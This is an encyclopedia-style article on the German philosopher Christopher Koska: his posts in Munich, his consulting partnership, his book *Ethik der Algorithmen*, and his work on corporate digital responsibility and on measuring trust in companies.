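# Christopher Koska: career and work on the ethics of algorithms and data

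## Koska's training, posts, teaching and consulting

Christopher Koska is a German philosopher who works on algorithmic ethics (*Algorithmenethik*), the branch of applied ethics concerned with the criteria people should use to judge and design algorithms and their use of data. As of 2025, he held a research post at the Munich School of Philosophy (Hochschule für Philosophie München) and was a partner in dimension2, a Munich consulting firm that advises organisations on data ethics. He has written a book on the foundations of algorithmic ethics, shorter pieces on trust and the responsibility of companies, and several papers from KAIMo, a research project on AI in child protection.

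Koska's two jobs share a subject, which matters when reading his work. As a philosopher, he writes about Corporate Digital Responsibility (CDR), meaning voluntary commitments by companies on data and digital technology that go beyond what the law requires. As a consultant, he belongs to a firm that sells help with such commitments. This presumably gives him a closer view of how organisations handle data than he would get from working only at a university. It also gives him a commercial interest in concluding that companies should do more than the law demands and will benefit from doing so. That interest doesn't refute his arguments, but it is a reason to want independent evidence for the claim that data ethics benefits companies. It is much less of a reason to be suspicious of his analysis of what an algorithm is.

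Like Koska, many contributors to *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, the anthology edited by Brink (2024) in which he has a chapter, combine academic and advisory work. Alexander Brink is a professor of business ethics at the University of Bayreuth, a founding partner of the Cologne firm CONCERN, and scientific adviser to the CDR-Initiative, a programme backed by a German federal ministry. The book documents the initiative's 2023 conference. Another contributor, Christian Thorun, holds a professor's title, runs the consumer policy institute ConPolicy and heads a division of the same initiative. Much of the German writing on CDR comes from people who also advise on it, and Koska's work belongs to that literature as much as to academic philosophy.

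### The institutions

The Munich School of Philosophy is a Jesuit university. The Zentrum für Ethik der Medien und der digitalen Gesellschaft (zem::dg) is a centre for the ethics of media and the digital society. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) funded KAIMo. The Center for Responsible AI Technologies (CReAITech) is a joint centre of the Technical University of Munich, the University of Augsburg and the Munich School of Philosophy.

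### Studies and doctorate

The notes that accompany Koska's publications contain very little about his education. The author note in *Künstliche Intelligenz und ethische Verantwortung* (2024), a collection on AI and ethical responsibility that he edited with the philosopher Michael Reder, gives his title as Dr. phil. but doesn't name the university, year or supervisor of his doctorate. His subject was probably philosophy, judging by his posts and publications, but the title doesn't confirm this because German universities award the Dr. phil. across the humanities. It is also not established where or what he studied before the doctorate.

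Koska's thesis may be his *Ethik der Algorithmen* (2023), whose subtitle translates as "in search of numbers and values". The book is structured the way German dissertations usually are, with an opening chapter that sets out the research interest, aim and working hypothesis, and interim results at the end of the main parts. But this structure also fits an ordinary academic monograph, and neither the publisher's description nor the author note to the English edition calls the book a dissertation.

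### Work with Alexander Filipović

The earliest datable part of Koska's career is his collaboration with the media ethicist Alexander Filipović. In 2017 they published a chapter on the social ethics of artificial intelligence, big data and virtuality, in a volume about what social ethics could offer the society of the future. In 2019 they published a short article on opaque AI systems. Its title is a question about whether the answer is state regulation or corporate responsibility, so Koska was interested in companies at least four years before the book came out.

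A year later both men wrote separate chapters for Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Unternehmensverantwortung im digitalen Wandel* (2020), a volume on corporate responsibility in the digital transition. Filipović wrote about media companies with Klaus-Dieter Altmeppen. Koska's chapter, in the part on global supply chains, covers the way from a digitalisation strategy to using data in practice. The editors began what they called a "booksprint" in the summer of 2019 with a public call for contributions. It drew 48 pieces by 83 authors from universities, companies and civil society, who were free to define corporate digital responsibility in their own way. Koska's chapter is therefore a contribution to a debate among practitioners and scholars rather than a paper for a specialist philosophy journal.

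It is not established whether Koska ever held a post at zem::dg, or in which years. The centre works with the Munich School of Philosophy. In *Einleitung*, the introduction to a conference volume, Kokoschka, Kosak and colleagues list it among the partners of a media ethics meeting held at the school in February 2024, but they do not mention Koska in that connection. He wrote with Filipović in 2017 and 2019, but joint authorship is not evidence of employment.

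### Reder's chair, KAIMo and the Center for Responsible AI Technologies

Koska is a research associate at the Chair of Practical Philosophy at the Munich School of Philosophy, which Reder holds. Practical philosophy covers ethics and political thought. Reder is also the school's vice president for research and a member of the directorate of the Center for Responsible AI Technologies, so Koska's known academic posts are all closely connected to Reder. The year Koska joined the chair is not established.

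Reder led the consortium behind KAIMo from this chair, and Koska coordinated the project, which ran from 2021 to 2023. Its name abbreviates the German for "Can an algorithm calculate morally in a conflict?" Koska's profile page at bidt, the project's funder, lists four of his publications from it: a chapter with Reder on AI assistance in moral conflicts, an article with Julian Prugger, Sophie Jörg and Reder on how trust moves from people to machines, a chapter on measuring trust, and a chapter in English on AI and reflection in child welfare.

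The profile still describes him in the present tense as coordinator of KAIMo, although the project ended in 2023, probably because nobody has updated the page. It marks two of the four publications as in press, and both came out in the collection that Reder and Koska published in mid-2024, so the text must be older than that. The author note in the collection also describes him in the present tense as coordinator, even though the project had ended by then. It is safest to read "coordinator" as a role he held from some point in the project until it closed.

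By June 2024 Koska was a postdoc at the Center for Responsible AI Technologies. Brink's anthology, which the CDR-Initiative dates to 13 November 2024, lists him as a "Senior Researcher" there. He may have been promoted, or both titles may describe the same job, since such titles are loose and authors tend to write these notes themselves, often months before printing. The author note in the English edition of his book, *Ethics of Algorithms* (2025), does not mention the centre. He may have left by then, or the note may just be short.

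The roles line up by date as follows. A dash means that the note has no entry for that role.

| Note | Munich School of Philosophy | Center for Responsible AI Technologies | dimension2 | KAIMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bidt, before mid-2024 | research associate | – | – | coordinator |
| Reder and Koska, June 2024 | research associate | postdoc | partner | coordinator |
| Brink, November 2024 | research associate | senior researcher | senior consultant | – |
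| *Ethics of Algorithms*, 2025 | research assistant | – | partner | – |

"Research associate" and "research assistant" are most likely both translations of the German title *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, which covers academic staff below the rank of professor. Koska's post at the Munich School of Philosophy is the only constant, last confirmed by a note for 2025.

In 2024, Koska listed his interests as data and algorithmic ethics and how companies put these into practice under the heading of CDR. The 2025 note in *Ethics of Algorithms* adds digital learning and educational media. This addition is related to his earlier interests, since the book already treats digital education as one of the fields in which algorithms raise ethical problems.

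### Teaching

None of the four notes in the table mentions a course, lectureship or teaching award, so it is not established what Koska has taught, where or when. Academic staff at German chairs often give seminars, and he may well have done so. His interest in digital learning media is a research interest and does not show that he has taught.

### The partnership in dimension2

The firm's full name is dimension2 economics & philosophy consult GmbH. According to its entry in the business directory Sortlist, *Dimension2 Economics & Philosophy Consult Gmbh*, it works for companies, public institutions and associations, and offers data consulting and digital strategy. In data consulting, it helps clients turn data protection rules into everyday practice that fits the organisation's culture, through talks with the people affected, measures of trust and lasting structures for oversight. In digital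 strategy, it combines economic planning with ethical reflection. The entry lists a team of five but no clients or reviews.

The directory entry is weak evidence for details such as the size of the team. According to the directory, the firm does not manage the entry, even though part of the text is in the first person plural, as if the founders had written it. The description of the services is broadly credible because it agrees well with Koska's own account of his interests.

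Koska's role at the firm is known only by title. He is listed as a partner in two notes and as a senior consultant (*Senior Berater*) in one, in Brink's anthology. In consulting these are normally different ranks, since a partner usually shares in the ownership or the profits and a senior consultant doesn't. Partner is the better-supported title because it appears in the 2025 note, which is later than the anthology. His clients and the subjects he advised them on are not established.

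The slogan in the directory is "Turn data ethics into your competitive advantage". According to the publisher's description of Koska's book, the main goal of algorithmic ethics is to find and justify ethical criteria "for sustainable value creation through the responsible use of data". Many philosophers would define the field without mentioning value creation. The phrase doesn't have to mean profit, and there is no way to tell whether Koska's consulting shaped his philosophical vocabulary or the other way round. Still, the book and the slogan are both based on the idea that responsible handling of data and economic success can go together.

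His choice of co-authors also shows the overlap. He wrote his chapter in Brink's anthology, about involving the people affected when a company designs scenarios for AI, with Susanna Wolf and Andrea Gocke. Both are data stewards at DATEV, a Nuremberg cooperative that makes software for tax advisers. Data stewards oversee how an organisation manages its data, and both women's job descriptions include data ethics. The chapter is in the book's section on applications, next to one about accessible digital services at a health insurer.

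Wolf is also the first author of the chapter on measuring trust, which she wrote with Jan Fiete Schütte, Marc Hauer and Koska. The Bavarian research institute bidt, which funded the child protection project KAIMo, lists the chapter among the project's results. By the end of 2024, Wolf was working on data ethics at the software company DATEV. There is no evidence that DATEV was ever a client of dimension2. The overlap between research and industry is not improper, and it may well be an advantage for research on trust in real organisations. But it does mean that Koska's academic and commercial work can't be neatly separated, because the same people and questions appear in both.

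### Main publications

- 2017: *Gestaltungsfragen der Digitalität* (Questions of shaping digitality)
- 2019: *Blackbox AI – State Regulation or Corporate Responsibility?*
- 2020: *Von der Digitalisierungsstrategie zur Datennutzungspraxis* (From digitalisation strategy to the practice of using data)
- 2023: *Ethik der Algorithmen* (Ethics of algorithms)
- 2023: *KI-gestützte Assistenz für moralische Konfliktsituationen* (AI-based assistance for situations of moral conflict)
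- 2024: *Künstliche Intelligenz und ethische Verantwortung* (Artificial intelligence and ethical responsibility)
- 2024: *Vertrauen im Kontext* (Trust in context)
- 2024: *AI-assisted reflection in child welfare*
- 2024: *KI-Szenarien gemeinsam gestalten* (Designing AI scenarios together)
- 2025: *Ethics of Algorithms*
- Year not established: *Die Verlagerung von Vertrauen vom Mensch zur Maschine* (The shift of trust from human to machine)

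## The book "Ethik der Algorithmen"

*Ethik der Algorithmen* is Koska's fullest account of the purpose of algorithmic ethics. J.B. Metzler published it in January 2023 in Techno:Phil, a series on the philosophy of technology, and Springer published Koska's English edition on 15 July 2025. According to the publisher's summary, Koska wants to help establish algorithmic ethics as an independent field, and his central task is to describe "the problem of transparency and control" in digital technology. He treats this as a "competence or empowerment problem", which roughly means that making a system transparent doesn't help people who can't use the information it reveals.

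About 60 pages of the book deal with what algorithms are, 90 with practical fields, values, dangers and criteria, and only 16 with proposals. The closing chapter, Koska's *Zusammenfassung und Ausblick* (2023), is at most four pages long. The table of contents and the summary show the order of the argument but give few of the reasons. The reasons for the central claim are easier to find in Koska's essay *Zur Idee einer digitalen Bildungsidentität* (2015), which predates his first chapter with Filipović by two years and covers some of the same ground. He may have changed his mind in the eight years between the essay and the book, so the essay is only a guide to the book.

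### Transparency as a problem of competence

The essay starts from the claim that people can't do without algorithmic filters. Koska compares a huge body of data to light, because a person sees as little in extreme brightness as in darkness. Someone who receives all the information at once can use none of it, so software has to select. He therefore rejects the writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger's advice to throw one's mobile phone away, and asks what would keep a person autonomous while a machine selects for them.

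Koska works with three conditions for autonomy. Two come from the philosopher Monika Betzler. Autonomous people control their motives, and they do so according to aims that are really their own. Koska adds transparency as the third condition. Users should be able to see a filter's criteria so they can check whether those criteria match their goals.

But he thinks that people who demand transparency may want either of two things. Maximal transparency would give people access to all the data about them at any time. Minimal transparency would give them a profile in a form they can do something with. Koska dismisses the maximal version as a serious measure because the data are too complex even for specialists. His example is the word vector, a list of numbers that represents a word and allows a sort of arithmetic with meanings:

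frog − tadpole + caterpillar ≈ butterfly

Koska cites the computer scientists Yoav Goldberg and Omer Levy, who explained how one such method works, asked why it produces good results, and answered "We don't really know". A customer who received her profile in this form would have all the information but understand none of it. The minimal version is also difficult because someone must decide how to simplify the profile, and Koska asks who would check for a hidden agenda.

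He also separates control over one's data profile from control over one's own decisions. In his view, a person with little control over her profile can still be autonomous, as long as she can question the options a machine offers, reject them or switch the device off. Handing tasks to a machine means giving up some control over data, but he worries more about people losing the ability to reflect and judge for themselves.

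The essay's German word is *Befähigung*, which means enabling someone to do something, and this explains the talk of competence. "Empowerment" is broader, because people can lack power as well as ability. Teaching helps people who lack ability, but those who lack power need rights or a better bargaining position.

### What an algorithm is

The book's second chapter begins with the arithmetic of al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician whose name gave us the word "algorithm" and whose procedures were rules for calculating by hand. Koska first treats "algorithmic thinking and acting" as a human practice, then turns to how people outsource it to machines. On this view, algorithmic ethics presumably also covers the decision to treat a question as calculable.

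The chapter's discussion of outsourcing covers three topics in turn. Formalisation means writing a problem in symbols so that someone can solve it by following rules, without knowing what the symbols mean. Symbolic representationalism is the view that thinking consists of operations on symbols that stand for things. Developers of self-learning systems no longer write every rule. They supply data and a goal, and the system adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit.

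Koska then asks what algorithms are, what they describe and what they are for. It helps to keep these questions apart when judging, for example, a program that ranks job applicants. The program is a series of instructions, it describes applicants by the features someone chose to record, and its purpose might be to cut the cost of hiring. A critic could accept that the instructions are correct and still object to the choice of features or to the purpose.

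One section of the chapter deals with the value-neutrality of scientific knowledge and another with the machine simulation of an ethical consciousness. His answers aren't clear from the headings. In the 2015 essay, he held that developers decide which data to collect and how to classify and weight them, so the "context" that a system assigns to a person is a construct. He held that even raw data are a "digital shadow" of reality. He would be unlikely to call a system built this way neutral. A bare procedure for sorting numbers may favour nobody, but Koska's point concerns systems that sort people using numbers somebody has already chosen.

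### Five fields and the values built into them

The third chapter takes up about half the book. Koska first describes five fields, in five to seven pages each: self-driving vehicles; the search for knowledge and news; online commerce and marketing; the processing of financial, insurance and health data; and digital education.

These fields differ in how easily anyone notices a mistake. A car crash is obvious, but a reader can't see the article that a news search left out, and a loan applicant rarely learns what terms the lender offered to others. Gapski's chapter *Medienbildung in der Medienkatastrophe*, in the same volume as Koska's essay, mentions a firm that granted small loans on the basis of 20,000 data points. No applicant could check such a decision without help.

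Koska distinguishes between conscious and unconscious ways of writing values into a system. A company does it consciously when it picks a goal, such as keeping users on a site for as long as possible. Developers do it unconsciously when they adopt categories or training data without noticing the assumptions built into them. He calls his model of this process *Verflachung* (flattening), a term that appears in the heading without a definition. It may mean that human situations lose depth when someone turns them into data, which would fit his remark about the digital shadow. Stefan Selke, writing in the same volume, describes a similar problem, in which people convert qualities into quantities to compare them and end up with averages that have little to do with anyone's life. But "flattening" could also refer to shallower content or weaker hierarchies, so this reading is a guess.

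The next sections cover the momentum (*Eigendynamik*) of self-learning systems and the different moral actors involved. The two topics are connected because once a system changes with its data, nobody can trace all the values in it to one person's choice.

### Five dangers

Koska covers five dangers in about a dozen pages, so he discusses each one only briefly. The dangers are familiar from the wider debate, and the explanations here follow common usage except where they refer to his essay.

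- **Social construction.** People invent categories such as "high-risk customer", and a numerical score then makes them look like natural facts.
- **Discrimination.** A system can disadvantage a group without recording who belongs to it, for example when postcodes stand in for ethnic origin.
- **Responsibility gaps.** A system causes harm, and no person fairly bears the responsibility for it.
- **Loss of digital self-determination.** Koska's word is *Entmündigung*, which once meant a court's decision to deprive an adult of legal capacity. In 2015 he warned that outsiders could steer people almost without their noticing.
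- **Decay of the public sphere.** Citizens who see different selections of news have less in common to argue about. In the essay, Koska describes the related "filter bubble": recommendation software looks for things similar to what a user already knows, so the selection narrows.

People normally blame others only for what they could foresee and control, which can leave a responsibility gap when a self-learning system makes a mistake. Suppose such a system wrongly rejects a loan application. The developers didn't write the rule behind the rejection, because the system formed it from data. The bank bought the system and can't inspect the rule. The clerk passed on a result she couldn't check. Each of them has a decent excuse, so the applicant may have no one to hold responsible.

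One reply is that whoever chose to use a system they couldn't predict is to blame for that choice. Another is to assign responsibility in advance. Balkow and Eckardt (2019), in *Verantwortung für algorithmische Systeme*, a discussion paper from the German association Initiative D21, stress the importance of defining responsibilities. Assigning a duty can determine who pays and who must repair the system, but not who deserves blame, so it may close the legal gap without closing the moral one.

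The earlier paper *Developing a Professional Ethics for Algorithmists* (Filipović, Koska and Paganini, 2018) assigns responsibility to everyone who commissions, designs or uses algorithmic systems. The bank and the clerk can then no longer pass responsibility to the developers. The risk is that when so many people share responsibility, no one feels much of it.

### Four tiers of criteria

The chapter ends with Koska's criteria for judging algorithms, in four tiers:

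| Tier | Criteria |
|---|---|
| General ethical aspects | human dignity; responsibility; the problem of enforcement |
| Directives for orientation | autonomy and digital self-determination; education, participation and justice |
| Criteria for weighing | individual goods against social goods; trust against transparency (control) |
| Formal and technical criteria | data and information security; privacy by design; data quality |

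The 2018 study may explain why enforcement, a practical problem, appears alongside dignity, a principle. Filipović and colleagues compared the professional ethics of six occupations, including medicine, social work and journalism, to find out what could compel "algorithmists" to live up to their responsibilities. They concluded that a binding professional ethics can work. Bertelsmann Stiftung, which published the study, warned in *An ethics for algorithmists* that the most important demands would otherwise remain "toothless". The comparison with medicine has a weakness, because most people who write software don't need a licence, whereas doctors do and can lose theirs.

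Autonomy's place on the list is also a little surprising. In 2015 Koska wondered whether algorithmic ethics should avoid the word, because people use it for incompatible things, but by 2023 he had evidently decided to keep it. Transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings with technology, use "autonomy" to mean the freedom to remake oneself. Their critics mean staying true to oneself, and companies often mean only that a customer accepted the terms and conditions.

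Trust and transparency are in tension, because people who can check everything have no need to trust. If they can check nothing, they must either trust or refuse to take part.

### An illustration: premiums from fitness data

In a hypothetical example that isn't Koska's, a health insurer charges €100 a month and introduces a 20 per cent discount for customers whose fitness trackers report enough steps. People were already worried about this idea in 2015. Gapski considered what would happen if insurers came to expect customers to track themselves, and Selke reported a YouGov survey in which 73 per cent of respondents thought contributions would rise if a customer's health got worse.

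**General aspects.** Dignity concerns whether the insurer still treats customers as persons or only as a set of readings. Carsten Orwat similarly argues that anti-discrimination law should protect human dignity and the free development of personality as well as equal treatment. Responsibility means that someone must answer for how the scheme treats the wheelchair user whose tracker counts no steps. This could be the insurer, the maker of the tracker or the developer of the pricing model. Enforcement depends on whether any authority can stop the scheme.

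**Directives.** Customers consent, but perhaps only by accepting the terms. A woman who walks for the discount may not be pursuing an aim of her own. Justice requires considering people who can't reach the target because of illness, disability or working hours.

**Weighing.** Active customers pay less and may become healthier, but these benefits must be weighed against the social good of sharing risks between the healthy and the sick. If the insurer still needs an average of €100 per customer to cover its costs, and half the customers earn the discount, the new full premium *B* must satisfy *B* × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 100. Customers without the discount then pay about €111, and active customers pay about €89. Unless the extra walking cuts costs by at least 10 per cent, customers without the discount pay more than before. For trust and transparency, the insurer could publish the formula, which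 would let customers check it but also show them how to cheat, for example by attaching the tracker to a dog.

**Technical criteria.** The insurer must keep the data secure and find out whether step counts are a reliable sign of health. Privacy by design means building data protection into a system from the start. Here, the tracker itself could check whether the customer reached the target and send the insurer only a yes or no. That would remove much of the privacy problem, but it would not help the people paying €111.

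The technical criteria can rule out a badly built scheme, but whether a well-built one is justified depends on how much weight risk-sharing has against cheaper premiums for active people. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the discount. A rule that justice or dignity overrides everything else might settle the question, but the headings don't indicate one. The criteria therefore appear to put the questions in order and leave the decision open. They are still useful, because an insurer that considered only data protection would have overlooked the higher premium.

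Koska is more decisive in his older essay, where he demands spaces in which people can disconnect from technology without fear of economic consequences. Taken literally, this demand rules out the discount, because a customer who takes off her tracker then pays €22 more a month.

### Law, oversight and the digital educational identity

In the fourth chapter, Koska makes three proposals, which concern the voluntary commitments of companies (CDR), law with independent oversight bodies, and a "digital educational identity". For each, he reviews the current situation, recalls the challenges and offers a perspective for design.

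In his 2015 essay, Koska proposed that algorithmic ethics set standards for minimal transparency and that an independent commission of experts check whether companies meet them, in order to prevent propaganda and covert manipulation. He added that experts must not completely take over the management of people's profiles, because the selection would then become a black box for citizens. He didn't specify who would appoint the commission or what it could do to a company that failed to meet the standards. The German edition's review of the law predates the EU's AI Act of 2024, and it is unclear whether the English edition updates it.

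The digital educational identity is the most distinctive of the three proposals. In the essay, Koska defines it as a virtual image of what a person knows in particular subjects, which recommendation software uses to select further material at the right level. In his example, a pupil reads an article about Leonardo da Vinci for a school talk. The article carries metadata, such as labels for its period and subject. Software can use these labels to suggest other artists immediately, with only a temporary profile of that session. If the pupil looks up a particular work and the software keeps a long-term profile, it can recommend seeing the original when she later visits Florence.

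Advertisers build profiles in much the same way, but the pupil could see and manage hers. The internet is full of profiles that users can't access and usually don't know about, which Koska calls "virtual zombies", a phrase he borrows from the author Yvonne Hofstetter. He hoped that such an identity could be a practical part of digital civics lessons and help people handle their data independently. He devoted about five pages of the book to the concept and left the details for later.

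Koska concedes that personalised selection can create a filter bubble, which is the opposite of a broad education. The record itself is also a problem, because a lifelong profile of what someone knows, and by implication doesn't know, would interest employers. The user's control over the profile offers some protection, but an employer could make access to it a condition of a job, just as the insurer makes step counts a condition of the discount.

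### Reception and objections

There seems to be no published review of the book, and it is unclear how often other scholars cite it. In October 2025, *Theologische Revue* published a review of a separate work, the collection by Reder and Koska. The objections that follow come from authors writing about similar ideas, not about his book.

One concerns the use of criteria in general. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, distinguishes setting ethical rules, following them in development and checking compliance, and argues that all three need constant reflection on the norms themselves. This applies to Koska's tiers, since somebody has to work out what dignity requires of an insurance tariff. He could fairly answer that he is not offering a checklist, because his criteria for weighing already require people to use judgement. But that leaves open who should do the weighing in a company that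 earns money from the result.

The idea that transparency is a matter of competence faces a more damaging objection. Gapski warns that expecting media education to solve such problems shifts responsibility onto the user. Skill also has limits. He cites research that inferred people's sexual orientation, intelligence and political views from their Facebook likes, and notes that companies can use other people's data to draw conclusions about someone who discloses nothing. Koska can reply that he asks for law, oversight and commitments from companies as well as education. In 2015 he already called scrutiny by experts necessary, though not sufficient. But the insurer's customer may understand the tariff perfectly and still have to pay €111. Digital education doesn't give her what she needs, which is a law against the discount or a competing insurer that doesn't offer it.

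## Company responsibility for data and the measurement of trust

Corporate Digital Responsibility (CDR) concerns decisions such as whether an insurer should refuse to base premiums on fitness data even if the law allows it. The consulting firm Accenture introduced the term in 2015 and listed five duties: to protect customers' data, to be open about their use, to support customers with nudges, to share the profits from their data fairly, and to provide data sets for research. Alexander Brink and Frank Esselmann brought the term into the German debate a year later. They argued that companies that recognise customers' and society's demands early can gain a competitive advantage, mainly through trust. The German literature on CDR therefore linked responsibility to profit from the start, and Koska need not have got the idea from consulting.

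*Digitale Verantwortung von Medienunternehmen*, by Filipović and Altmeppen, takes its account of corporate digital responsibility (CDR) from the 2019 article by Koska and Filipović. In this account, CDR consists of voluntary rules that a company bases on values and treats as binding. A company that deletes customer data by the legal deadline is only complying with the law, but deleting it a year earlier because customers wouldn't expect the company to keep it is CDR. The obvious weakness of this definition is that a company can usually drop rules it has set for itself.

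CDR grew out of corporate social responsibility (CSR), the idea that companies have duties to society and the environment. Koska isn't sure that the two will stay separate. He cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thinks we are probably the last generation to notice a clear difference between online and offline life. If Floridi is right, it may eventually make sense to speak only of corporate responsibility. For now there are some new duties to work out. Filipović and Altmeppen mention research by Grigore, Molesworth and Watkins (2017), whose examples include customers' rights to things they own on a platform and employees' freedom from digital surveillance. Digital companies also have to deal with old CSR topics, including taxes and working conditions.

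### From strategy to practice

Koska's 2020 chapter, *Von der Digitalisierungsstrategie zur Datennutzungspraxis*, is about the gap between the values companies publish and the way their employees use data. European companies are often fully occupied with obeying the law. They also publish mission statements to win the trust of customers and investors, but Koska thinks the statements give most employees hardly any practical help.

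He is just as critical of ethical guidelines for data. Many of them, he writes, only translate and condense existing law. They may help employees who don't yet know the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and outsiders can learn about some of their rights from them. But a company's promise to obey the law adds nothing new, and Koska calls CDR of this kind a mere tool for communication and marketing. He doesn't count or compare guidelines, so this is an expert's judgement, not a survey result.

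Koska also objects to companies that reduce CDR to climate policy. In his view the core of CDR is the ethics of data use, though cutting emissions matters too. He argues this from the history of the word "digital". The monk Bede, who died in 735, recorded a Roman system for showing numbers up to 10,000 on the fingers, so digital representation doesn't depend on ones and zeros. The important part is the data, and algorithms describe how people use them.

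Koska sorts companies by how much value they create from data and how they justify using them:

| | Little value from data | Much value from data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes beyond the law ("legitimate")** | C: a conservative company with its own additional rules for data; guided by values | D: an innovative company that benefits itself and its customers and respects social values; maximises benefit |
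| **Keeps to the law ("legal")** | A: a classic company that collects data only for its immediate business; minimises risk | B: a digitalised company that uses every legal option; maximises profit |

He recommends D and warns that companies in C may soon play only a minor role. He attributes this warning to economic forecasts but doesn't cite any.

Almost any company can claim to be in D. The insurer with the fitness discount could point out that active customers pay less, that it gains useful data, and that society values exercise, but the customers who pay €111 would put it in B. The model lacks a rule for deciding whose benefit counts when customers' interests conflict.

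According to Koska, employees who write a mission statement together quickly agree on values such as trust, transparency and courage, but nobody knows what these words require in a particular product. Employees who find that the values conflict with their daily work, he says, respond with indifference, cynicism or rejection.

His solution is to stop producing abstract principles and make CDR part of ordinary work with data. Employees should decide together what an ideal such as transparency involves. He takes three questions for this from the 2019 article: how much transparency the law requires, how much is technically possible, and how much is morally desirable. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application. The law might require a general explanation of how the software works, while the engineers could release every number in the model. The applicant probably needs something in between: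 to know which facts about her would have to change for the bank to approve the loan.

In the chapter, Koska proposes a change of direction more than a procedure. He asks employees to interpret the ideals, but he doesn't say who should lead the discussion or who decides if they disagree, and he gives no example of a company that has tried this. The one concrete incident he describes is a leak of patient data that the broadcaster BR and the news organisation ProPublica uncovered. He uses it to explain why people distrust businesses built on data.

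According to the author note, Koska was then a partner in dimension2 and a co-initiator of the CDR-Lab in Munich, so he was advising companies on these questions too. The note also lists him as a freelance research associate at zem::dg, which means he had a role at the centre by 2020.

Three years later, *Ethik der Algorithmen* places CDR alongside law and independent oversight bodies, so Koska presumably sees voluntary commitments as adding to regulation rather than replacing it.

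### Do voluntary commitments change anything?

In the same 2020 volume, Ranisch and Schöttl argue that voluntary principles may change little. Koska's remarks about guidelines support this view, because if most guidelines only repeat the law, most companies would behave the same without them. He could answer that the objection applies only to bad CDR, but then companies need a reason to prefer the demanding kind, which costs more and nobody can force on them.

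One reason companies take responsibility is fear of the consequences if they don't. Initiative D21's *Denkimpuls Corporate Digital Responsibility* (2025) attributes the growing number of voluntary commitments to companies' wish to avoid damage to their image, changes in consumer behaviour and legal trouble. In Koska's table, this wish to minimise risk is the motive of a company in A. It can lead to good conduct, but only where customers or courts are likely to notice bad conduct. For example, a loan applicant who never learns what terms other people received won't know to leave a bank that treats them unfairly.

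The evidence on what companies do is also mixed. Lautermann and Frick (2022) examined how 62 large German companies covered digital responsibility in their sustainability reports, and found gaps and weak practices as well as better ones. Their idea of CDR is wider than Koska's and includes opposing the concentration of power in digital markets and using political influence responsibly, duties that a dominant company has little commercial reason to accept. The study is limited by its reliance on sustainability reports, since a company may do more or less than it reports.

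Initiative D21 sees CDR gaining importance in business and research, and the German government's CDR-Initiative has adopted fairness as a central principle. In February 2026, Armando Schrödter submitted a dissertation in Düsseldorf on CDR as a way for companies to sustain and enhance their legitimacy, the same idea Koska puts in the upper half of his table. None of this shows that companies with CDR programmes treat data better than others do.

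When Koska wrote his chapter, the EU had no AI Act, and a company that tested and documented a risky AI system was often doing so voluntarily. Where the Act now requires these steps, they count by Koska's definition as compliance rather than corporate digital responsibility (CDR). A company that hasn't changed its practice since 2020 may therefore have less CDR today than it had then.

### Measuring trust

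Koska also argues that companies should go beyond the law because they need their customers' trust. He wrote in 2020 that trust in data-driven business was at a lasting low. *Vertrauen im Kontext*, a 2024 chapter he wrote with Susanna Wolf and two others in Reder and Koska's collection, examines how a company could measure trust. As evidence that trust benefits companies, the chapter cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, which found that users tend to be most loyal to the IT company they trust most. This is some support, but people may also come to trust a company because they have used it for years, and the finding doesn't show that CDR creates trust.

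Wolf and colleagues define trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with regard to X. A tax adviser (A) might trust a software company (B) to store payroll data safely (X), but not to predict which of her clients will go bankrupt. A survey that only asked her whether she trusts the company would not distinguish between the two. Wolf and colleagues also distinguish trust in whole systems, such as democracy or AI, from trust in a particular institution and trust between individuals. Their chapter is mainly about trust in institutions.

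To describe what makes B worth trusting, they use the ABI model of Schoorman and colleagues (2007), named after ability, benevolence and integrity:

| Aspect | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | B can do what it offers | product tests; surveys |
| Benevolence | B wants to protect A's interests | surveys |
| Integrity | B acts consistently and keeps to its own principles | checks of whether the product meets value-based goals; surveys |

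Wolf and colleagues reject the easiest measures of trust, the share of people who accept a product and how fast they adopt it, as too unreliable. There is no agreed level at which acceptance indicates high trust, and people may use something they distrust because the alternatives are worse or more expensive. More recent studies cited by Walczok (2026) support this, finding that the use of AI keeps rising worldwide while many people grow more sceptical of its results and reliability.

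So they propose to measure trustworthiness instead and to tell customers the result, using four instruments.

- **Tests** compare a product with minimum values that the company sets in advance, for example for data quality or for equal treatment of groups. The people who design the product shouldn't also design the tests, because they could pick only tests it will pass.
- **Audits** are systematic, documented examinations. A company can audit itself, a customer can commission an audit, or an independent body can carry one out.
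- **Certificates** are worth as much as the organisation that issues them. The strongest come from accredited certifiers, and each EU country has exactly one body that accredits them.
- **Lists of criteria** allow a comparison between similar products, for instance by the ratio of criteria a product meets to those it fails.

Under this scheme, customers who can't inspect the software still have to trust the auditor and the body that accredits the auditor. This may be the most realistic answer to the tension between trust and transparency in Koska's book, since few customers could carry out the checks themselves.

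The ratio of criteria met to criteria failed is less convincing. A product that meets 18 of 20 criteria scores 9, and one that meets 16 scores 4. But a sensible customer might choose the second product if the first fails on data security. Wolf and colleagues admit that no checklist is complete and that such a score can't express absolute trustworthiness, but they don't explain how to weight the criteria.

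They call trustworthiness an "external" value that depends on the attitudes and situation of the person who trusts, unlike "internal" properties of a product such as security or robustness. This also creates a conceptual problem, because a product test covers only internal properties and so couldn't measure trustworthiness. It would be simpler to treat trust as the customer's attitude and trustworthiness as whatever makes that attitude reasonable. Tests and audits would then be evidence of trustworthiness, and only surveys or behaviour would be evidence of trust.

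### The DATEV data catalogue

The chapter's practical case comes from the software cooperative DATEV, whose data ethics group supplied much of the experience behind it. Staff from across the company helped write DATEV's data ethics guideline, and DATEV won a German CDR award for the project in 2021. The project is close to what Koska had called for a year earlier.

A data catalogue is one tool for putting the guideline into practice. It records what data the company holds, the purposes for which employees may use them, and who is responsible for them. For example, a data scientist who wants to find out how well a program automates customers' work looks up suitable data in the catalogue, checks the permitted purposes and contacts the person responsible. Her results then go into the catalogue as new data with their own permitted uses. DATEV was also considering a request form on which she would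 state which company values the project serves, whom it affects, and what risks it involves.

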